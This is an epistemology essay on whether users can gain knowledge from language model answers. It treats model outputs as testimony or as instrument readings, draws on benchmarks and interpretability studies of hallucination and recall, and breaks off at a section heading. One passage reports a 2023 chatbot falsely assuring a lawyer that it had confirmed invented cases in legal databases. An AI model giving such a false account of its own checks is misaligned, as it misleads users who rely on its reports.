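On the usual view, knowing something involves believing it, so a model that believes nothing knows nothing. This would be a problem if a source could give only the knowledge it has. Philosophers discuss a similar idea about deduction called counter-closure, the principle that people who come to know something by deducing it must know the premises. The counterpart for testimony is that a hearer can come to know something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. In an article in the journal *Social Epistemology*, Matteo Baggio critically examines whether counter-closure principles stop AI systems from generating knowledge they don't possess.

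We have reason to doubt such principles. A host counts 41 guests and concludes that 60 chairs will be enough, but there are really 42 guests. The host doesn't know the premise, because it is false, but still seems to know that there are enough chairs. Stella's case is a counterexample to the version about testimony.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another case, in which members of a United Nations commission divide up the work on a population report. One member might establish that North America's population has risen, another that Central America's has stayed the same, and a third that South America's has fallen. The published report states all three findings together, though no single member yet believes the combined claim. Readers can presumably still learn it from the report. A model that combines facts from several documents may also state something that no human author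 knew.

The principle is also hard to apply to language models. The version about testimony matters only if the model testifies, and most of those who think it has no beliefs conclude that it doesn't testify. If the answer is an instrument reading, the user reasons from the premise that the model produced "1887", which the user knows, and from whatever the user knows about the model's accuracy.

### Reading the output like a gauge

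A user can chat with a system and still treat it as an instrument. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, because on the leading theories words have meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, follows social conventions or has the right causal links to the world. On this view, users can understand this and still chat by making believe that a character is talking to them.

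Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He called such reactions delusional. Mallory thinks the secretary was no more deluded than a theatergoer who cries when a character dies.

People can learn facts through make-believe. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is without believing that Italy is a boot. Similarly, people "ask" a pocket calculator for a sum and learn from its "answer", because its outputs reliably match correct arithmetic. Mallory doesn't determine which chatbots are reliable enough to learn from, and leaves that to other work. The treaty user needs to know whether the chatbot is reliable, because the user actually believes that the year was 1887.

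On a standard account by Ernest Sosa, another American philosopher, such a user needs an instrument that is reliable in the situation and a non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is, such as a record of good results or someone's recommendation. Iizuka suggests requiring stability instead of reliability. A clock that always runs ten minutes fast never shows the right time, but someone who knows this can still tell the time from it.

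Iizuka holds that the category depends on the user. Someone who takes an output at face value regards the model as a testifier, and someone who corrects for its habits regards it as an instrument. For example, ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" with Japanese words for losing, including one for losing a lawsuit, and a translator who had noticed this could put in the right word. Millions of people can question one chatbot over and over to map its errors and share what they find, whereas questioning an acquaintance this way would be rude.

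Iizuka shows that a good filter can make up for a mediocre source when a user takes answers at face value. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the user accepts 90% of its true answers and rejects 90% of its false ones. Out of a hundred answers, the user accepts 54 true ones and 4 false ones, so about 93% of the resulting beliefs are true. But the user who simply believes "1887" has no filter for the treaty's date, because 1886 and 1887 look equally plausible. Someone who accepts true and false answers at the same rate is right 60% of the time, as often as the model.

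Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that most of the filters people normally use to judge claims work poorly on chatbots. Readers look for an established authority, but Magnus thinks a chatbot can't be one because it has no concern for truth. They also look for the style of an expert, which a chatbot can imitate without the expertise. They can still reject absurd answers, as when ChatGPT named Karl Popper as a source of the name "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", but an answer's plausibility is little reason to believe it.

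Readers also test a source on things they already know, but ChatGPT could do well on a widely discussed topic in the philosophy of science and badly on a related, obscure thesis. If a model correctly dates the Treaty of Versailles to 1919, that is little evidence of how accurate it is on minor fishing treaties.

Magnus's examples come from the ChatGPT of 2023, whose answers to a lawyer included a false assurance that it had confirmed invented cases in legal databases it could not consult. A system that can search may link to an archive, which has ordinary authority, at least for users who open the link. Asking the same chatbot again can also be useful, though Magnus sees little value in it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for one person, which was a clear sign of guessing. Three identical answers would have been less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

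### What the treaty user needs, and what becomes of the statistics

A reductionist would tell the user to find out how often the model answers questions like this one correctly. Suppose it gets nine in ten such dates right. The user can then reason that the model gave 1887, that nine in ten of its answers of this kind are true, and that the year was therefore 1887. This looks just like concluding that the bus was blue because nine in ten buses are. The problem about bare statistics applies here in full, but it isn't specific to machines, because a reductionist's grounds for believing a friend have the same form. Unless a good track record amounts to more than a proportion of similar cases, human testimony has the same problem.

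On the anti-reductionist view, people have a default right to believe what they are told, so the user needs no track record and there is no statistical inference to object to. This helps only if the right extends to machines. Reid based it on human nature, and one would have to argue that a developer's training can play the same part. The right also lapses when there is reason for doubt. A user who knows that models hallucinate, for example by inventing obscure dates, has such a reason, and would need statistics on how often this happens to answer it.

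The assurance view requires someone to take responsibility for the answer. A library would do this if it checked a model's dates and published them under its own name. A user who has only the model's output gets no such assurance and can only treat the output as evidence, which leaves the statistical problem unsolved.

Lackey does not extend her approach to machines. Applied to a language model, it would require the model to be reliable about minor treaties, and the user to have some reason to rely on it and no good reason to doubt it. Reductionists require more than this. Lackey's conditions also leave open what reliability is. If it is only a high proportion of true outputs, then reasoning from lottery odds is reliable too, and her approach needs something more to explain why the ticket holder doesn't know that the ticket will lose.

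A user who treats the model as an instrument needs evidence that it works, and if they use Iizuka's method they also need to know the model's habits. They may still have more than bare statistics. People trust a thermometer because thermometers of that kind are usually right, but its reading depends on how warm this room is. Blue Bus's market share, by contrast, would have been the same whichever company's bus caused the accident. Calling the model's answer a reading or testimony doesn't settle whether "1887" depends on when the two states signed in the way that a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature.

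## Does a statistical mechanism make an answer merely statistical evidence?

Someone who calls the answer "1887" statistical might mean that the model drew it from a probability distribution, that the model had no record of this treaty and gave a year typical of similar treaties, or that the user's only evidence for it is how often the model is right. One of these can be true without the others, so showing that the mechanism is statistical doesn't show that the answer is bare statistical evidence.

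A human speaker's answer can rest on proportions alone. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, mentions someone who assumes that whoever holds a job belongs to the social group most likely to hold it. If this person says that the new nurse at a clinic is a woman, they are relying only on a base rate, however sure they sound.

A statistical mechanism can also report what is written in a particular record. Suppose a program trained on samples of handwriting reads the faded date on the original treaty. It computes a probability of 0.93 that the last digit is a 7 and 0.07 that it is a 1, and prints "1887". Its training and output are statistical, but it printed the 7 because of the ink on this page.

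The Blue Bus witness also had a success rate, so having one can't make the model's answer bare statistical evidence unless it does the same to all testimony. Chiao (2023) points out in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* that a prosecutor can present the same fingerprint either as a link to the defendant or as the probability of finding another match in some population.

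That leaves the question of what the answer itself rests on, and a high success rate can hide this completely.

### Accuracy without information

Vandenburgh gives the example of a disease that 2% of patients have. A test that returns "no" for everyone would be right about the 980 healthy patients in a thousand and wrong about the 20 who are ill. It would be 98% accurate, but useless for diagnosis.

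Bayes' rule shows why the test is uninformative. The rule multiplies the odds of a claim before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Before the test, the odds that a patient is healthy are 980 to 20, or 49 to 1. The test is certain to return "no" whether the patient is healthy or ill, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 49 to 1.

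By contrast, a test that gives the right result for 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones is less accurate overall, at 90%, but its "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. That result raises the odds of being healthy to 441 to 1, a probability of about 99.8%.

Language models can give answers of both kinds. Suppose a user asks whether an obscure Victorian engineer was a man or a woman, and 99% of Victorian engineers were men. One model has no record of this engineer and answers "a man", as it would for any engineer of the period. The likelihood ratio of this answer is 1, so the odds that the engineer was a man stay at 99 to 1.

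Another model has a record of the engineer's birthplace and answers "Dudley". Suppose that a hundred towns were equally likely beforehand, that the model names the right town 90% of the time, and that its errors fall evenly on the other 99 towns. Before the answer, the odds of Dudley were 1 to 99. The probability of the answer "Dudley" is 0.9 if the engineer came from Dudley and about 0.001 if not, so the likelihood ratio is 891. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%.

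The answer "a man" is more likely to be right than "Dudley", but the user could have had all the evidence for it without asking the model. The two answers differ much as market-share evidence differs from an eyewitness's testimony. A user who didn't know that nearly all Victorian engineers were men might learn something about the profession from the answer "a man", but not about this engineer in particular.

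An answer can be bare statistical evidence even when its likelihood ratio is well above 1, so a ratio of 1 can't be the test. Suppose that a fifth of the engineers were born in Scotland, and that 60% of those engineers but only 5% of the others had Scottish-sounding names. A model with no records of the engineers answers "Scotland" whenever the name sounds Scottish. If a user asks about an engineer named MacGregor, the model's answer has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises the odds that the engineer was born in Scotland from 1:4 to 3:1. Yet the answer supports the claim only through the proportion of engineers with such names who were born in Scotland, and a user who had already taken the name into account would gain nothing from it.

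### Thomson's causal account

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986, as Chiao summarizes her account, that what the defendant did causes individualized evidence but not statistical evidence. A robber's DNA is on the knife because the robber held it, but the Blue Bus Company already had its share of the traffic before the accident happened.

The account classifies the medical and engineering examples well. When a test always returns "no", the patient's health plays no part in producing that result. The engineer's birth in Dudley led someone to record it, and the record led to the answer. MacGregor's birthplace did not cause the answer "Scotland", at least if the family simply had a Scottish name.

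Chiao repeats an objection that several philosophers have made, using the prison yard example, in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard. If Jones, one of the 99, had not taken part, the evidence would have been that 98 prisoners did. Jones's conduct therefore helped cause the statistic, so the statistic should count as individualized evidence against him.

A defender of Thomson can answer that the causal connection has to be of the right kind. Jones added one to the total, but so did every other attacker, and the total would still have been 99 if Jones had stayed out and the one innocent prisoner had joined in. The figure depends on what Jones did but doesn't distinguish him from any other prisoner. This seems a good answer, though it means that a causal connection alone isn't enough to make evidence more than statistical.

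The same complication arises for the engineer. His own biography may have been among the thousands of documents from which the model learned to associate Victorian engineers with men. If so, the fact that he was a man contributed very slightly to the answer "a man". But it did so in the way that Jones contributed to the 99, and the model would have given the same answer about a woman.

### From the signing to the screen

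Suppose the two states did sign their fishing treaty in 1887. A clerk wrote down the date, a government gazette printed it, and a historian copied it into a book that somebody later put online. During pretraining, the developer's software ran that text through the system and adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, which made "1887" more probable after the names of these states. When the user asks, the weights give "1887" a high probability, and the random draw selects it.

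Chiao denies that language models' answers have the right causal relationship to the facts. On this view, a model completes "The first person to walk on the moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the most likely to follow in its training data. That is true, but they are likely to follow because Armstrong walked on the moon and people wrote about it, so the two explanations describe different parts of the same causal chain. Someone who finds this chain too indirect would have to explain why a similar chain is good enough for readers of an encyclopedia, who also depend on strangers copying from one another.

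The chain can break, though. If the historian misread the gazette, the answer traces back to the misreading and not to the signing. The date may never have appeared in the training text, or may have appeared only once and had too little effect on the weights. Text about a more famous treaty of 1878 may lead the model to favor that year instead. Even when the weights favor "1887", random sampling can produce a different answer. A system that searches first has a shorter chain, from a document to the prompt to the answer, but this also breaks if the document is wrong or if associations learned in training override it.

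The weights can also hold a trace of a fact that doesn't show up in the answer. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested recall of who wrote academic papers. For papers with at most two citations, almost no answers to an open question were correct, but performance was well above chance when the test offered a choice of answers, even in stricter versions. The paper concludes that the failure is mainly one of retrieval, not a complete absence of the information, much as a person may recognize a name they couldn't have produced.

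Any of these breaks can occur without showing in the answer. A model that has lost the connection to this treaty can still produce a year from what it learned about other treaties. That year also has causes, but they don't trace back to this treaty.

### How many facts leave no trace

A theorem by Kalai and colleagues concerns how often the chain between the facts and the weights breaks. It extends the earlier result by Kalai and Vempala to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know".

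The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of sorting them from false ones. The sorting task uses a pool in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can sort this pool if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's rate of writing falsehoods is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, minus some corrections. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model cannot sort the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it will also tend to write wrong ones.

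To estimate how common such cases are, they use the singleton rate. This is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice and two other people's once each, the singleton rate is two tenths. Writing *s* for this rate, *N* for the number of examples and *m* for the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, the theorem gives, with a probability of at least 99%:

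error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, and standard pretraining tends to keep it small. For birthdays, *m* is 364. With a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is about 18% minus δ for a hundred million examples and about 8% minus δ for a million, so the simple rule that errors match the singleton rate needs a lot of data.

A model could memorize every birthday that appeared once in its training data and still satisfy the theorem's bound by inventing birthdays that never appeared there. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that models get once-seen facts wrong.

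The result also depends on several assumptions. Each question has a single right answer, drawn at random with equal chances and independently of every other answer. Each fact can be written in only one way, the training data contain no errors, and the model is asked the same mix of questions as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where the data contain mistakes or a fact can be written in several ways.

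In the engineers example, if the only possible answers are "a man" and "a woman", there is just one wrong answer, so 2/*m* equals 2 and the bound drops below zero. The formula then doesn't guarantee any errors. With a hundred possible birthplaces, 2/*m* is only about 0.02. The theorem is therefore informative when there are many possible answers and no pattern to guide a guess, which is also when a model without a record of the answer can't rely on base rates.

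### Recall and guessing inside the model

All this assumes that recalling and guessing are different processes in a language model. Since both produce a probability distribution over the next word, one might suspect that the model does the same thing in both cases and is sometimes right by luck.

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) tried to tell when GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, already old by then, recalled a fact and when they guessed it from cues. In their example, a model might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has a record of the Swedish author's birthplace or because her name sounds Swedish. Earlier researchers had drawn conclusions about recall from 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, but Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these completions probably relied on such cues.

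They therefore built separate sets of examples. The examples of answers from cues were about invented people, of whom no record could exist. The examples of guesses were answers that changed when they reworded the question. They corrupted the model's internal state and restored it piece by piece to find which pieces mattered to the answer. Recall depended heavily on processing in the middle layers, while late processing at the end of the prompt was critical for guesses and for answers from name cues. So the MacGregor model and the Dudley model both have real counterparts, sometimes within the same system.

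Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found something like a familiarity signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate patterns. Some patterns were active almost only for players, films, cities and songs that the model could supply facts about, and others almost only for those it couldn't. They repeated the finding in a Llama model. Their labels were rough, since they counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and they acknowledge that it might have guessed some of these.

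When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" pattern, the smaller Gemma model declined nearly every question, even one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" pattern, the model made up facts about a player who doesn't exist.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, seems to decline questions by default. Internal features that promote the response "I can't answer" are active when a user asks something, but features for familiar names suppress them, as happens with "Michael Jordan" but not with the unknown "Michael Batkin". The model can therefore answer wrongly when the name is familiar but it lacks the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write.

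*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) confirms that a model can be familiar with a name without having the facts. Brzezinka tested four sizes of a Polish model on famous, obscure and invented names. Given one famous name and one invented one, a simple measure of the model's internal activity ranked the famous one higher at least 95% of the time, even in the smallest model. But of 42 famous athletes, there were none about whom the smallest model answered correctly every time, and only 19 about whom the largest did. A typical error was to identify the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly and add a world title he never won. It was also much harder to use the model's internal activity to tell right answers about famous athletes from wrong ones than to tell famous names from invented ones. The signal seldom affected what users would see, since only 3 of 2,520 answers about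 athletes were refusals or hedged.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) uses a small experiment to show how similar the two processes can look from outside. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, gave the real Mount Cook in New Zealand a height of 3,724 meters and the invented Mount Silverhorn about 2,800, and its probabilities were almost equally spread out in both cases. Inside the model, the paper's method found words such as "volcano" and "climbers" for Mount Cook, but only round numbers such as 1,100 and 1,200 for Silverhorn. The examples were chosen by hand, and the method may miss some information in the model. Still, the invented mountain's height, like the engineer's sex, appears to be inferred from what is typical of the category.

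*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why models answer when they have signs that they shouldn't. It studied ten models with questions that have no answer or lack the information needed for one, and compared each model's preference for starting an answer with its preference for starting something like "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but on average the models still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the network that favor answering tend to act in earlier layers, while parts that favor declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the date of the treaty.

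Hallucinations may not all have the same mechanism. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict hallucinations, and that these neurons are already predictive in the base model. But *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that the team tested whether their detector worked on other datasets and did not directly measure whether the same neurons mattered in each.

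Much of this evidence comes from small models, but newer ones still confuse familiar and unfamiliar names. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize a specific person behind 14 to 20% of invented names. The models tested also gave the right gender for more than 99.9% of the public figures they recognized, but this is limited evidence of recall because a first name usually indicates gender. Country of residence is harder to infer from a name, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 got it right 87% of the time.

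Asking for details that a guess is unlikely to get right can separate recall from guessing without examining a model's internals. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) does this by asking 36 models an open question about a person or project and comparing each reply with a reference answer. A reply counts only if it shows memory of that particular person or project. Lucky guesses and replies that merely echo the question score zero.

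### The same words from two sources

On Thomson's account, the answer "1887" is individualized evidence if the model recalled it but not if the model guessed it, even though the same model, with the same success rate, produces both answers. The user can't tell which happened, so two users with identical screens could have different kinds of evidence. That may seem strange if justification depends on what the user can tell.

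Witnesses raise the same difficulty. Someone who never saw the accident but knows that most buses in town are blue can tell a court "It was a blue bus" in the same words and with the same confidence as someone who saw it happen. We conclude that the first witness is not an eyewitness, not that eyewitness testimony is bare statistical evidence. Lawyers ask witnesses where they were standing partly to find out whether they saw what happened. A user can likewise ask a model how it got the year, but the reply is another output, which may also come from a record or from what such replies usually look like.

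## How often are models wrong, and can users tell when?

A user who can't tell whether a model recalled "1887" or guessed it can still judge the answer by how often the model has been right. People who use these systems every day usually have a rough idea that the answers are nearly always right. Researchers who tested leading models in 2025 and 2026 found error rates from 2% to more than 60%, depending on what they asked.

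### Short questions from memory

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of short factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without searching, and may decline. The net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Declining leaves the score unchanged, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

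In autumn 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers, 68%. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong and didn't fully answer the other 10%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. It gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right, and declined or partly answered the rest, so it got about 59% of all the questions right and 5% wrong.

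A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know how often the model is right when it answers. The rate is about 76% for Fable 5.1 and 93% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly overall, but an answer from Gemini 4 Carbon deserves more confidence.

A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer most questions, which makes it of little use. In the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, MiniCPM5-1B gave wrong answers to 1% of the questions it didn't get right, the lowest share of any model. The model is tiny and can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question.

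The leading models are improving quickly. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly and 37% incorrectly. A few months later, Fable 5.1 got 67% right and 24% wrong on the earlier version of the test. But an answer from a newer model isn't always more likely to be right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, with its predecessor, Mythos 5. The newer model declined to answer less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, so its net score stayed about the same.

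### When the model can look things up

Search should help with obscure facts, and it is necessary for recent news, because a model's training text stops at some date (June 2026 for Fable 5.1). But search can also introduce errors. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao 2025) describes how Google's AI Overview, which summarizes search results, cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. This was an error but not a hallucination, because the claim did appear on a web page.

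Models also make mistakes even when they have the documents they need. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, such as credit memos and committee minutes. Each model answered each question three times. The models were right 83 to 89% of the time when the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and 68 to 81% of the time when it held all the documents.

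The number of linked look-ups mattered more. An analyst who wants to know whether a fund may buy more of a stock, for example, has to find the rules in force on the right date, the relevant clause in them and the fund's current value. Every model scored above 90% on questions that needed two look-ups, even with the full folder, but scores on questions that needed five ranged from 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 71% for Fable 5. Only seven questions needed five look-ups, so the scores on those questions are rough. Sánchez also found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how the grading program matched answers.

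### Research problems in physics

The best results come from theoretical physics, where one might have expected the worst. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished problems collected from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighboring areas much longer. Each has an answer, usually a number, that nobody could look up or easily guess. The models could write and run programs, and they tried every problem once with web search and once without. The table shows how many of the 50 problems they solved.

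| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

When it could use search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and no other model solved it either. Search made little difference on average, from which Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. Finding the right paper didn't guarantee the right answer. For example, on a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini and GLM used a paper's formulas for five dimensions without adapting them.

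At first Astra seemed to have made several more errors. When the team went back to the experts who had set those problems, it found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and the corrected solutions matched Astra's answers. A measured error rate is a rate of disagreement with an answer key, and for the strongest models, errors in the key may now account for a good part of that disagreement. Rechecking only the disagreements could make a model look more accurate than it is, since nobody would notice a mistake that it shared with an expert. Independent mistakes rarely lead to the same number, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so their mistakes may not have been independent of the model's.

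How testers choose questions also affects the result. The best model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard expert questions, had scored only 25% by August 2025, though models have improved a great deal since then. Low scores were partly built in, because contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had got wrong. Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, kept problems whether or not AI could solve them.

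### One question, several success rates

On the university-level problems in *Physics* (2025), GPT-6 Astra got 94% right in atomic physics and 80% in optics. Suppose a student asks it how a laser beam bends as it passes through a cloud of cold atoms. The question is about both atoms and light, and nothing about it makes one field the correct label. The answer seems 94% likely to be right if the student counts the question as atomic physics, but 80% if the student counts it as optics.

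This is the reference-class problem. A single case belongs to many groups with different success rates, and the rates don't show which group to use. Using only questions in both groups would be better, but their success rate could be above 94% or below 80%, and someone would have to test enough of them to find out. The optics figure is already based on only 51 problems, so some of the gap may be due to chance. Each further narrowing leaves fewer questions, until only the student's own question remains and the success rate is either 0 or 100%.

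The treaty question has the same difficulty, with a much wider spread of accuracy rates. It is a short factual question, and Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 93% of those right when it answers. But it is also about something few documents mention, and in the test of whether models could recall who wrote little-cited papers, models without answer choices got almost nothing right. At the other extreme, Shao cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were invented when the topic was one that scientists broadly agree on.

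How often a model is wrong depends on the form of the question as well as its topic. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six smaller open models on concepts that don't exist. The models made up an answer 33% of the time when asked what such a concept meant, but were wrong only 16% of the time when asked whether it existed. The rates for individual models ran from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3. In *HalluScore* (2026), which used Arabic questions designed to provoke errors, plain knowledge questions caused the fewest factual errors, while questions with a false assumption built in misled every model. "When did the two states renew their fishing treaty?" is such a question if they never renewed it.

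A model that is right about nearly every claim can still often produce long reports that contain an error. The news site Aigazine reported OpenAI's finding that 0.8% of the claims made by its GPT-5.2 Thinking model were wrong, on prompts meant to resemble real conversations, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. If errors occurred independently at the 0.8% rate, an answer with seven or eight claims would have about a 5.8% chance of containing one, and an answer with fifty claims would have about a one-in-three chance. Errors probably cluster in practice, so the real figure for long answers may be lower.

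Models with identical weights can get different scores. Anthropic measured a net score of 57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, while Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, scores of 43 and 46 on the two versions of its test. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that sometimes pass a question to another model, which may account for part of the gap. Rankings also vary by subject. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, did worse overall than GPT-6 Astra in *Physics* but slightly better on classical mechanics.

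This also applies to evidence that doesn't come from machines. The Blue Bus Company might run 90% of the city's buses but only 40% of those on the street where the accident happened. A witness who is right 70% of the time overall may be right much more often in daylight.

### How far to trust a model's own confidence

A user might try to avoid choosing a group by asking the model how sure it is of this particular answer. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 that question on tasks that included trivia, reading and logic. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

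The models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, as people tend to be, so subtracting nine points from every reported confidence wouldn't fix the problem. In one task, the models were given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They estimated the age at which the person would die and stated how likely the estimate was to fall within a given margin. For a margin of one year, they reported 34% confidence on average, but US life tables put the true probability at about 10%. Confidence that changes too little with difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. To correct for this, a user would have to know how hard the question is for the model, which is difficult to judge for someone who has never heard of the treaty.

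Confidence matched accuracy more closely in models that reason before answering. On the task about life spans, the five reasoning models averaged 54% confidence and 54% accuracy, while the other six averaged 67% confidence and 53% accuracy.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested fifteen models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them with the Brier score. For each answer, this takes the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and squares it. A model that states 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, and the average over all questions should be as low as possible. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and always states 25% would average 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best,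 with 0.103, and a human volunteer who could search the internet for a minute per question scored 0.105.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones. The blind guesser who always states 25% is perfectly calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, and if it had stated 82.7% for every answer it would have been perfectly calibrated too, with a score of 0.143. It scored 0.103, so its stated confidence must have distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent.

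That success didn't carry over to a different kind of question. In another of Sánchez's tests, a simple quiz about charts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both had an average stated confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Calibration therefore has its own reference-class problem, since a user who knows that a model's "98%" was accurate on one test doesn't know whether it is accurate for a question about a treaty.

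A model's stated confidence sometimes closely matches its accuracy. On proof tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy at its highest confidence level was within one percentage point of its stated confidence. For Gemini 3.1, the gap at that level was twelve points.

### What readers notice

Most answers come without a stated probability of being right, so readers have to judge them from the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. In the part that used the models' ordinary explanations, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

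On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling which answers to doubt. Given a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, they rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal probabilities, which participants didn't see, ranked such pairs correctly 75 to 78% of the time.

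A rough calculation shows how little a reader's impression adds. Suppose four in five answers are right, and a reader sorts them into convincing and doubtful ones. Suppose also that the reader's ratings of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the reader draws the line midway between their peaks. A reader with a 59% success rate on pairs will then find about 56% of the right answers and 44% of the wrong ones convincing. The convincing answers will be right about 84% of the time and the doubtful ones about 76%. With a 78% success rate on pairs, the figures would be about 91% and 62%. Iizuka's imagined user, who accepted 90% of true answers and only 10% of false ones, was far more discerning than either of these readers.

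Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and the two matched 82% of the time. Participants had some reason to follow the model, because when they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

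Most of these participants were not experts in the subjects, and the models are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they still make may be harder to spot. In the physics problems, Chandra and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5.5's errors as subtle, whereas some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert. Experts can also misjudge answers, since some of Astra's correct answers had looked wrong when compared with the physicists' own solutions.

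Spot checks can also mislead. Sánchez documents a case from real use in which Fable 5 combined accurate tables of numbers with invented claims about what lay behind them. A reader who checked a few of the numbers would have found them correct and might well have trusted the rest. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that parts of the same answer can belong to groups of claims with very different success rates.

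### What "it is usually right" is worth

Suppose the treaty user believes "1887" only because they think the model is usually right. They probably formed that impression from answers they already knew or could easily check, such as the date of the Treaty of Versailles. Those successes are little evidence that the model is right about an obscure treaty.

A physicist who asks GPT-6 Astra for a calculation like those in TheoPhysEval is much better placed than the treaty user, because the test covers the same kind of task in similar conditions and the model got nearly everything right. The treaty user would need a comparable test, such as one of this model on the dates of minor treaties, with the same search setting. It should count only the questions the model answered. If nine in ten of those answers were right, a credence of about 0.9 in the date 1887 would be reasonable.

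Without a test like that, the user can't tell from "usually" whether to be 50% confident or 95%. This is a problem even for the threshold view, on which a high enough probability justifies belief. On that view, the user is justified in believing "1887" only if the probability is high for an answer like this one, and high average accuracy on other questions doesn't establish that.

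## Would the model have said it if it were false?

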